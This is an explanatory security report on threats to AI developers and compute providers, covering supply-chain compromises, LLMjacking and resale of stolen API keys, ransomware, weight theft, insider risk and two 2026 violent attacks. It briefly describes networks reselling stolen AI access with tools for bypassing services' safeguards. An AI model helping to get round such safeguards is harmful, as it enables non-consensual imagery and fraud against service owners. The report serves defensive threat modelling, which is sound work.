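# Criminal and ideological threats to AI developers and compute providers

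## What does an AI company have to protect, and from whom?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train and offer advanced AI models. Many of them run their models on machines from compute providers, which own or rent out the data centers and chips used to train and run models. Both kinds of company hold things worth stealing and run services that many people rely on. They are also the subject of arguments about jobs, war, electricity and the future of humanity. They therefore attract criminals who want money, as well as people who want to make a political point or stop AI altogether.

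Some of the hostility has allegedly led to physical attacks. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* reports that in April 2026, US federal prosecutors charged a Texas man over an alleged firebomb attack on the home of an AI company's chief executive. Days earlier, 13 bullets had struck the home of an Indianapolis city-county councilor who had supported a data center project. Courts had yet to rule on the allegations when the organization published its account, and two incidents are too few to establish that there is a movement. But such different targets suggest that the people and things needing protection extend well beyond the AI itself.

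### From a question to a power line

When someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, the message goes from their phone to the developer's software, which checks their account login, fetches the earlier conversation from a database and passes the text to a group of servers. Those servers hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, in the memory of specialized chips. The chips generate the reply piece by piece, and it returns by the same route. The servers sit in a building that needs cooling and a great deal of electricity, which arrives over transmission lines and through a substation that lowers the voltage to a level the building can use.

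Two OpenAI outages in December 2024, neither caused by an attack, illustrate how many parts of an AI service can fail. In one, on December 26, OpenAI reported that a power failure in a cloud provider's data center pushed error rates above 90% for ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and many of the interfaces that other companies' programs use. The Daily Ittefaq identified the provider as Microsoft. OpenAI kept copies of its databases around the world, but the provider had to switch a whole region over to them manually, and ChatGPT took more than seven and a half hours to recover fully. One interface, for plain text completion, kept working. This suggests that the models could still run and that the other services failed because they had lost access to ordinary databases.

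Two weeks earlier, a software fault took down almost everything OpenAI offered for four hours. *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (Willison, 2024) relays the company's explanation that a new monitoring service made thousands of machines send resource-intensive requests at the same moment to the systems that manage them. An attacker would not need access to the model to take a chatbot offline.

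An attacker could start at either end of this chain. User accounts are at one end, and they have grown more valuable as AI applications have gained access to other things. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a warning from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that such applications may connect to sensitive files, credentials and browser sessions. The developer's code and customer databases come next, and the databases hold private conversations, business documents and payment details. The code is exposed partly because developers write so little of it themselves. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella et al., 2025) describes attackers who planted malicious code in shared machine-learning models and in packages for the programming language Python. Anyone who downloaded these let the attacker in. This is a supply-chain compromise,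 in which an attacker reaches a target through a software or service supplier that the target trusts.

Model weights need separate treatment because their theft can't be undone. A company can restore a crashed service and replace a stolen password, but whoever copies the weights can run the model from then on, without the developer's monitoring. In a May 2025 policy, since replaced, Anthropic committed to protecting its weights against a list of groups that included corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that this must include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are cloud providers. This is a problem even if no cloud company would steal from its own customer, because anyone who bribes or hacks the provider's staff gets whatever access the staff have.

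An AI company also has to protect the buildings and electricity it depends on. The Counter Extremism Project lists substations, transmission lines, cooling, water, contractors and roads as things a data center relies on. Much of this is off-site and belongs to other organizations, so the company that would suffer most from losing it often has no power to guard it.

Suppliers are involved at every stage. Help Net Security reports that ENISA gives the example of a ransomware attack (one that locks up data and demands payment) on a single Swedish IT firm, which affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. AI developers have had smaller incidents involving suppliers. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use the company's models. They used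 models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable, and this access stayed open for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took model weights or reached customer data, and that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

People and offices also belong on the list, although they play no part in handling the recipe request. Staff can be harmed, and they can also give an attacker access to everything else, willingly or not.

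### The parts of a threat model

Security teams need more than a list of assets to decide what to do first, so they write a threat model, a structured account of what they have to protect, from whom, why those people would attack, by what routes, and with what consequences. The *threat modeling* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defense of a system or piece of data.

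Suppose an AI company dismisses a software engineer but doesn't cancel her login. The asset is the company's source code. The adversary is the engineer, and her motive is anger at the dismissal. Her capability is her knowledge of the code and where it is stored. Her opportunity is the login that still works. The route runs from that login to the code store, and the consequence is that the code becomes public and the company spends months replacing whatever the leak has exposed. Cancelling the login would prevent this attack, even though the engineer would be just as angry and just as skilled.

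Companies can do little about attackers' motives or capabilities, so they spend most of their defensive budgets on reducing opportunities, blocking routes of attack and limiting the consequences.

Other schemes divide the parts differently. NIST's *threat source* entry combines intent and method. According to The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, NIST's guide to risk assessment describes adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, and lists them alongside human error, equipment failure and natural disaster. Both OpenAI outages would count as accidents. The distinction matters because a human attacker, unlike an equipment failure, may respond to better protection by moving to a less protected target, which security researchers call target substitution.

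In AI, "threat models" can also mean the ways that AI models themselves might cause harm, as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Here the phrase always has the older meaning, in which the company is under attack.

### Five kinds of adversary

Leaving states aside for a moment, the people who might attack an AI company fall roughly into five kinds.

| Adversary | Usual aim | Usual means | Limits |
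|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking criminals | Money, from ransom, fraud, or the sale of data and access | Deceptive messages, stolen logins, ransomware, supply-chain compromise | Need a buyer or a victim who will pay; tend to drop targets that cost too much effort |
| Hacktivists | Attention for a cause, embarrassment of an opponent | Denial-of-service attacks, defaced websites, leaks | Most attacks are brief and do little damage |
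| Violent individuals or cells | To punish, frighten or kill people they blame, or to stop AI by force | Weapons or fire, against people, homes and offices | Few people, little money, rarely any technical access |
| Direct-action groups | To halt an activity or make it too costly to continue | Blockades, occupations, trespass, sometimes damage to property | Depend on volunteers and sympathizers; arrests wear them down; many rule out harm to people |
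| Insiders | Money, revenge, conscience, or obedience to someone outside | Access and knowledge that their job gives them | Access often stops at the edge of the job; activity logs can identify them |

The figures here for online groups cover European organizations of every sort, not AI companies in particular. Boutemeur and colleagues analyzed 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025 and linked almost 80% of them to hacktivists. Nearly all of the hacktivist incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic so that real users cannot reach it. Only 2% of the hacktivist attacks caused an outage, according to IT-Administrator's *ENISA*, a German summary of the findings.

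ENISA's next edition covers 8,257 incidents from calendar year 2025. Of these, 57.3% were ideologically motivated, 29.2% were financially motivated and 6.3% were espionage, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report on the edition, *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*. ENISA still ranks financial attacks as the most serious near-term threat. Representatives of critical European organizations have dismissed denial-of-service attacks as background noise and worry far more about ransomware.

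Incident counts are a poor guide to danger, partly because they are skewed. Hacktivists and ransomware gangs announce their attacks, while Boutemeur and colleagues note that espionage typically comes to light between six months and more than four years after it happens. A secret theft of model weights could be missing from these counts for a long time.

The limits in the table may also be loosening. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. The main difference is now orchestration, roughly how well they organize tools and steps into a working operation. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught on its own service, so it can't show how common such attackers are. Still, a defender who rules out a route because hacktivists lack the skill for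 it should probably check that assumption every few months.

Insiders are the group for which it is hardest to define the limits of protection. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted employees among its adversaries but excluded those who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights, even though these employees could do the most harm. The 2026 policy is more ambitious, at least as a recommendation to the whole industry. It suggests that once AI can automate top-level research, developers will probably need controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive.

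### Groups that are not what they seem

The table leaves out states, but states sometimes act through front groups, which are supposedly independent groups that a state runs, pays or directs. Boutemeur and colleagues give two examples of states using hacktivist names: Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which they associate with the Russian state-linked hacking group Sandworm, and CyberAv3ngers, linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A later section covers the evidence on what such groups have done in wartime.

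Groups also borrow from each other in other directions. KillSec began as a pro-Russian hacktivist brand and opened a ransomware platform in June 2024. Moonstone Sleet, a North Korean group, has used a criminal gang's ransomware. ENISA expects more of this borrowing and warns that it will "increasingly hinder tracking", as quoted in Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*.

For a defender, the main problem is misjudging the attacker's capability. A company that prepares for volunteers with a rented flooding tool may face a military unit instead. Anthropic's 2025 policy addressed this by classifying attackers by their resources instead of their names. It excluded from its scope state programs that target the company specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. States' own spying on AI companies is a large subject, with much stronger attackers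 and its own grades of defense. This report covers it only where a state hides behind, hires or equips a non-state group, because the victim often cannot tell which of the two it is facing.

### Where protest ends and crime begins

The Counter Extremism Project finds that most opposition to data centers is lawful and rests on practical concerns such as electricity prices, water, noise and land. Marches, petitions, boycotts, planning objections and harsh criticism of named executives are lawful protest in a democracy. An employee who resigns and publicly explains why, or who reports a danger through a protected channel, is not an insider threat.

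People who engage in civil disobedience break the law openly and without violence, and they usually expect to be arrested. Protesters who sit in front of an office door and refuse to leave may commit an offense, but they don't endanger anyone's life, and a company that responds as if they did has misread them. Sabotage damages or disables property or systems. A denial-of-service attack is sabotage, even if the attackers consider it an online sit-in. Some sabotage is more dangerous than the saboteurs intend, because the power line that feeds a data center may also feed homes or a hospital. A threat of violence can be a crime even if the speaker doesn't mean to act on it. Violence against people is the most serious category, and the law treats it the same way whatever the attacker's cause.

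These categories are based on conduct rather than belief. Of two people with the same view of AI, one may write to the planning board while the other watches an engineer's house. The Counter Extremism Project therefore tells analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action. It cites a count by the Soufan Center, a security research group, that found hundreds of threatening posts about AI data centers, a small fraction of the wider discussion. Treating all opponents as suspects would make those few cases harder to find among thousands of harmless ones. It might also persuade some campaigners that peaceful methods are closed to them.

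### A worked example

Calder Fen Cloud is an invented compute provider. It has two data centers and rents chips to three AI developers, one of which has just signed a contract with a defense ministry. A short threat model for it, with one online and one physical case, might look like this.

| Part | Extortion | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Customer data and the systems that run both sites | Electricity supply to the larger site |
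| Adversary | A ransomware gang | A small cell that has split from a lawful protest campaign |
| Motive | Money | To stop work that the cell regards as helping a war |
| Capability | Practiced at intrusion and negotiation; no special interest in AI | A handful of people with simple tools |
| Opportunity | A maintenance contractor has permanent remote access | Some utility equipment stands outside the guarded area |
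| Route | From the contractor's systems into Calder Fen's | Physical damage to the utility's equipment |
| Consequence | Days of outage, a leak of customer data, possible loss of a tenant | Hours or days without grid power, perhaps for neighbors as well |

In both columns, the opportunity for an attack comes through another company. This is fairly common in the industry and easy to miss when a company lists only its own property. Calder Fen can end the contractor's permanent access this week at little cost. But it cannot fence the utility's land, so it would do better to limit the effects of an attack there, with backup generation or an agreement to move tenants' work to the other site.

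The right-hand column is also new. The cell had no reason to choose Calder Fen before the ministry signed, and nothing inside either building has changed since. A threat model the company wrote last year would not include this threat.

The form has no line for likelihood, so Calder Fen's managers will have to estimate it from evidence about real gangs and cells. The form also has no column for the lawful campaign that the cell left, because the campaign's members are not adversaries. They still petition the council about the larger site's water use.

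## What do profit-seeking criminals want from AI developers and compute providers?

Criminals can make money from an AI company in four main ways. They can steal its data and demand payment to keep it private. They can lock its systems and demand payment to unlock them. They can use its chips or models without paying and resell the access. Or they can take its code or model weights to sell or hold for ransom. Gangs have used data theft and ransomware against hospitals, schools and factories for years, and they see AI companies as just another target. Reselling stolen access to AI models is newer, and it accounts for a large share of the confirmed cases at AI companies in 2026.

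### Extortion over stolen data

In data extortion, criminals copy a company's files, show a sample, and threaten to publish or sell the rest after a deadline. If the company pays, they promise not to release the files, but the company has no way to check that they keep that promise. TechRadar's *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (2026) notes that the criminals may leak the files anyway or attack again within months, and that police and security professionals generally advise against paying.

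Some extortionists may have nothing to publish. On November 18, 2026, a ransomware group called The Gentlemen listed the chipmaker Nvidia on its website with a ten-day countdown and no files. A day later it posted screenshots that nobody has independently authenticated. On December 3 a second gang, Inc Ransom, claimed to hold 650 gigabytes of Nvidia's data, which may be the same archive repackaged, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026). Nvidia says it has found no sign of a breach of its systems. Inc Ransom complained that most of the Nvidia executives and staff it had phoned about the leak showed little interest. It then published what it said were their phone numbers, which is a form of doxxing (publishing people's private details to expose them to harassment or harm).

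A listing on an extortion site is therefore weak evidence of a theft, but companies can't ignore these listings altogether. In 2022, a group called Lapsus$ did breach Nvidia and leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia gets a 10-day 'ransomware' countdown* (2026).

Lapsus$ also appears in the best-documented recent case involving AI developers' suppliers, the attack on Mercor. Mercor is a startup that recruits experts to produce training data, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In late March 2026, a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their applications to AI models. According to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*, TeamPCP obtained the credential for publishing new versions of LiteLLM by first compromising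 Trivy, a tool that developers use to find security flaws in their software.

Two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, according to Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data*. They collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected organizations, according to teiss, a security news site. It was the first to publicly admit being a victim, according to SANS (2026), a security training institute. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code, and put the data up for auction. Mercor has confirmed the breach and the link to LiteLLM, but not the amount of data taken.

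It is unclear how Lapsus$ got in after TeamPCP had done the early work, but it may have bought the credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google, which tracks TeamPCP under another name, has seen the group sell AI credentials to other criminal groups.

Meta halted its work with the startup Mercor after a supply chain attack, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). Mercor may have lost more in business than any gang would have asked for, and extortionists rely on this. For a supplier with a few very large customers, the threat of losing one can be a much stronger reason to pay than the cost of cleaning up.

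### Extortion over locked systems

Most large ransomware gangs run as a franchise. The operators write and maintain the software, and "affiliates" use it to break into companies in return for a share of the ransom. Affiliates usually keep about 80%, but a gang called The Gentlemen reportedly offers 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang*. The offer seems to attract affiliates. The security company Check Point attributed 13% of the ransomware attacks publicly reported worldwide in October 2026 to the group.

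An attack on a compute provider can also destroy its customers' data. In August 2023 the Danish hosting company CloudNordic told customers that attackers had encrypted all its servers and both sets of backups, and that most customers had lost everything they kept there. It believed the attack spread while it was moving servers between data centers, when machines that were already infected were connected to the internal network it used to manage all its servers. The company said it could not and would not pay, so the attackers probably earned nothing, even though many businesses lost their websites and email.

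An AI developer in the same position could lose its training data and its checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Rebuilding those might take months of computing. Backups that an intruder can't reach remove most of the pressure to buy a decryption key, but they don't help against a threat to publish stolen files, so many gangs copy files before encrypting them. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a gang locking up a leading AI developer's systems, though nothing about AI companies makes them immune.

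### Stolen model access and computing time

AI developers charge business customers by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word, and bill whoever owns the API key. Anyone who steals the key can run the model at the owner's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after "cryptojacking", in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

In 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated that one early campaign could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*. By 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, was seeing victims charged more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that these cases came from banks, retailers, technology companies and transport companies on three continents.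 Most of the intruders got in with a stolen cloud credential.

Some specialists break in and collect API keys, while others run what Google calls an LLM Mixer, a service that pools stolen access and sells it by subscription. A mixer called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, when a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google thinks it could only make a profit at that price with stolen keys. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes earlier services that spread traffic over dozens of victims so that no single bill would stand out. Their customers wanted sexual images, malicious scripts or school essays, and some were ordinary people in countries where ChatGPT is banned.

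A victim's loss can be much bigger than the thief's income. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, but it doesn't need to recover that amount because it didn't pay for the tokens and loses nothing by wasting them.

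Theft is only one source of cheap access. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes resellers who open thousands of accounts to use up the free credits, pay with stolen cards, or route their customers' questions through another company's support chatbot. The developer or the chatbot's owner usually bears the cost. Each trick yields little, so resellers depend on automation, and even a small obstacle at sign-up can make the business unprofitable.

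In October 2026 the thieves turned to the platforms where programmers build and host AI applications, which store keys for many customers. The cloud security company Wiz counted at least 14 such platforms that reported incidents from the start of October to early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group. One platform, Northflank, told customers to assume that every stored secret had leaked and to replace them all. Another, Zeabur, announced it would close because of its incident.

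Wiz also followed two stolen keys. Somebody tested each with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use began on the fourth day for one key and the seventh for the other, and totaled about 2.5 million requests, costing more than $100,000 at list prices. A company that notices the test request therefore has several days to cancel the key before heavy use begins.

#### Fireworks AI

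The most serious case of the autumn was at Fireworks AI, a company that runs open AI models for other businesses and was worth $17.5 billion in July. It had two break-ins in three weeks. In the first, which it detected on October 6, attackers used an employee's credentials to reach customers' stored secrets and data. On October 23, intruders broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used this access to run their own work on the machines and take more customer data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, puts the second theft at tens of thousands of files.

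The losses spread to Fireworks' customers. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that the attackers took personal data such as names, birth dates and license numbers, according to Inc. Russia. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks an access key. The attacker obtained the key, found further credentials, and used them to publish a malicious extension. Cursor blocked the last of this activity on November 1.

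Attackers who hacked Fireworks AI stole transcripts of conversations that users of Notion, a note-taking service, had with its AI. The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the morning after it first heard of the breach. But UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the early notice suggested only artificial test data was involved, and that Notion waited five more days for a confirmed list of what the attackers had taken.

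Fireworks replaced its credentials, removed unnecessary privileges, hired outside investigators and notified law enforcement. Gil reports in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* that the company says the evidence points to a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking. If that is right, the thieves were after model access and took the drivers' licenses along with whatever else they found.

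#### Misuse behind someone else's account

Stolen access also hides who is misusing a developer's services. Developers watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible, but a buyer using a stolen key appears in the logs as the company it was stolen from. Microsoft has accused a network it calls Storm-2139 of this sort of misuse. It filed a civil suit in December 2024 and later named four alleged developers of the network's tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

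Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members of the network collected customer credentials exposed on public sites, used them to access accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and resold that access with tools for bypassing the services' safeguards. Users allegedly made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft makes these claims as a plaintiff, and they remain allegations.

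#### Renting chips on someone else's bill

Criminals take raw computing time in much the same way. In April 2026 an attacker found an exposed credential for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and used it to rent high-performance graphics chips on the victim's account. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) lists this among several thefts of computing power. Google expects criminals to favor LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Black-market prices are consistent with this forecast. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that the average price of AI-related accounts more than doubled during the year.

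### Theft of code and models

In the second quarter of 2026, Google's investigators worked on several cases in which extortionists stole AI models, source code or prompts. A healthcare company lost drug research and one of its own AI models to a gang that threatened to publish both. A company that generates media with AI lost code, prompts and the scripts that run its models. Google didn't name either company or say whether either paid, so outsiders can't check the details.

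The attackers who breached Fireworks took datasets and what the company calls "incomplete models" from a limited number of accounts. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* describes the loss as including model weights, so criminals have stolen weights of some kind.

Criminals have had plenty of opportunities to steal from AI companies. Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found that 65% had leaked working passwords, keys or similar secrets on GitHub. Some of these secrets could have exposed private models, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*.

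Selling a stolen model is harder than stealing it. A mixer can sell access for $60 each to thousands of people who need no equipment. But a buyer of a large model's weights needs a lot of expensive chips to run it, can't openly build a business on it, and can download decent open models for free. In most cases the owner probably values the weights more than anyone else does, so ransom is the more natural plan.

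### Getting in through staff

Many of these thefts began with impersonation, which takes less effort than exploiting a software flaw. The criminal pretends to be a colleague, a supplier or the IT department, and asks the victim to share a password or click a link. One group that Google tracks set up a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users. Visitors who followed its instructions handed over a live login session, so their passwords and two-step verification no longer protected them.

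In November 2025 an attacker used a deceptive text message to get into Mixpanel, which OpenAI paid to measure how people used its website for developers. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that Mixpanel detected the intrusion on November 8. The attacker exported a file with limited identifying information about some of OpenAI's API customers and a small number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI says the file contained no chats, passwords, keys or payment details.

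OpenAI received a copy on November 25, told the public the next day, and stopped using Mixpanel. The loss is more serious than it sounds because it exposed a list of people who build software on OpenAI's models. These people are likely to hold valuable API keys, and whoever has the list can write much more convincing messages to them.

Bribing an employee costs more, but it is harder to detect because the employee's login is genuine. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid a small group of overseas support agents to copy customer records. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, dismissed the agents, promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked, and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals'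 arrest and conviction. It estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

AI developers also use similar outside workers. In 2026, data labelers at outside vendors used Anthropic's models beyond their assigned work without being bribed. A gang looking for someone to bribe would probably start with contractors like these, who have some access, modest wages and little loyalty to a company that doesn't employ them.

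### An extortionist's arithmetic

Consider Calder Fen Cloud again, the invented compute provider whose maintenance contractor has permanent remote access. All the numbers here are invented too. A gang considering an attack could estimate its expected gain as

expected gain = (chance of payment × size of payment) − cost of the attack

Suppose the gang thinks Calder Fen has a 25% chance of paying $2 million, and that the attack would cost $100,000 in wages, tools, purchased logins and the risk of arrest. The expected gain is $500,000 minus $100,000, or $400,000. Calder Fen is considering three defenses, each of which changes a different term in this calculation.

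| What Calder Fen does | Chance of payment | Payment | Cost to gang | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | $2 million | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Keeps backups that an intruder can't reach | 10% | $2 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Deletes customer data it no longer needs | 25% | $1 million | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Ends the contractor's permanent access | 25% | $2 million | $300,000 | $200,000 |
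| All three | 10% | $1 million | $300,000 | −$200,000 |

On these numbers no single defense makes the attack unprofitable, but the three together do.

The formula leaves out a few things. A gang can't see a company's backups from outside, so good backups won't deter it from breaking in. They only help Calder Fen refuse to pay afterwards. Once the gang is inside, it has already spent most of the $100,000 and has good reason to try to get whatever it can. Keeping backups and deleting data deter gangs only if enough companies do so for gangs to expect less money from compute providers in general. A company that refuses to pay therefore helps other companies but takes some losses itself.

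A positive number also doesn't mean that the gang will attack Calder Fen. The gang may choose an easier host instead (target substitution), so better security at one company can lead to attacks on another.

The cost of an attack is also likely to fall. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more widespread within months (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*). Google has described a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. If AI cut the gang's costs by 70%, an attack on Calder Fen with all three defenses in place would cost $90,000 and have an expected gain of $10,000, so it would again be worth doing, but only just.

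The income from LLMjacking has to be calculated differently, because the victim never decides whether to pay. It depends on how much usage the thief can charge to the stolen key before somebody cancels it. Backups and a firm policy against paying ransoms therefore don't help, but a spending limit on each key and a quick response to strange requests do.

### Have criminals stolen a frontier model?

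There is no public evidence that criminals have stolen the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models from a leading developer. The Fireworks theft comes closest, but Fireworks' business is running open models, so the stolen weights were probably customers' adaptations of those. RAND, a US research organization, has listed dozens of ways someone could reach a developer's weights, but that isn't evidence that anyone has used them.

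In February 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen direct attacks on frontier models by "advanced persistent threat" groups, patient and well-funded hackers who mostly work for states. This is mildly reassuring about states, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, and Google can only report what it is in a position to see.

A gang that stole frontier weights for ransom and didn't get paid would almost certainly have announced it, because these gangs use publicity to put pressure on victims. The Gentlemen even listed Nvidia as a victim without showing any files. Given the lack of public reports, it is fairly safe to conclude that no gang has stolen frontier weights and been refused a ransom. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a quietly paid ransom, a private sale, or an unnoticed theft.

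Companies' early statements aren't conclusive either. Fireworks at first said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. It later found that attackers had accessed both, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Fireworks may have been honest both times, since investigators often need weeks to work out what an intruder copied, and sometimes the logs they need don't exist.

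The absence of known weight thefts might also be due more to cheap alternatives than to good security. People who only want to use a frontier model can rent stolen access for the price of a restaurant meal, and those who want to imitate one can use distillation, which means training another model on its answers to millions of questions. Google says it now regularly faces distillation campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts. Both methods are easier than stealing the weights and are probably good enough for most criminals. A state that wanted the weights could give criminals a reason to steal them by offering to buy them, and a gang that sold them would have no reason to announce it.

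## Why have some opponents of AI turned to violence?

The people who stole from Mercor and Fireworks AI wanted money and, as far as anyone can tell, had no particular opinion of AI. The April 2026 attacks on the homes of an Indianapolis councilor and of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered the attackers nothing to sell. Researchers who try to explain violence against AI often discuss these two attacks, so the public evidence on each is worth knowing.

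### The shooting in Indianapolis

For months, residents of a historically Black neighborhood in Indianapolis had protested against a plan by Metrobloks, a Los Angeles developer, to build a data center there. Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’* that one of their reasons was that the area had already suffered from industrial pollution. Ron Gibson, who represents the neighborhood on the City-County Council, supported the plan and pointed out that the land had been vacant for years. On April 1, residents packed a meeting of the city's development commission to object, but the commission approved the rezoning.

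Just before 1 a.m. on April 6, someone fired through Gibson's front door while he and his eight-year-old son were at home. Nobody was hurt, but bullets landed a few steps from the table where the boy plays. A note on the doorstep read "No data centers." Most accounts report 13 shots, but Gibson said there were at least 15 at a council meeting that evening, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. He added that people were free to disagree with him about the project but never to threaten violence.

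The police called the shooting an isolated, targeted incident, and the FBI joined the investigation. More than six months later, nobody had been arrested, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian magazine report. With no charges or plea, the public evidence of motive is mainly three words on a note. Judging by the note, the data center was the likely reason, but it isn't clear from the note whether the shooter lived nearby, belonged to a group or meant to kill anyone. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, writes that many of Gibson's constituents opposed the project but only one took violent action. However, nobody has shown that the shooter was a constituent.

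### The firebombing in San Francisco

The second case has a suspect, video footage and a long document. The fullest account is an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). The statement had to show only reasonable grounds for an arrest, and it contains none of the defense's evidence.

According to Villalobos, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10 and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document. Nobody was injured. When he entered his plea in May, officials still hadn't said whether Altman was at home during the attack.

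The document has three parts. In the first, the author writes of having killed or tried to kill Altman, advocates killing others, and lists names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second is about the danger that AI will cause human extinction. The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos adds that Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the attack. If he did write and send it, he wanted other people to read his views.

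Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm for this purpose. The complaint describes no gun, although some news reports said he was charged with possessing an "unregistered gun".

California prosecutors brought heavier charges, accusing him of attempted arson and of trying to murder Altman and a security guard, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). These charges carry sentences of 19 years to life.

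Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, who blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" and called the charges excessive. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems.

At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of the usual prosecution. Ward said the defense was not seeking diversion for now and that her client had been in acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a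 trial, for August 19. By late October, Moreno-Gama had also pleaded not guilty to the federal charges. The charges remain unproven, and the main dispute is whether he intended to kill anyone.

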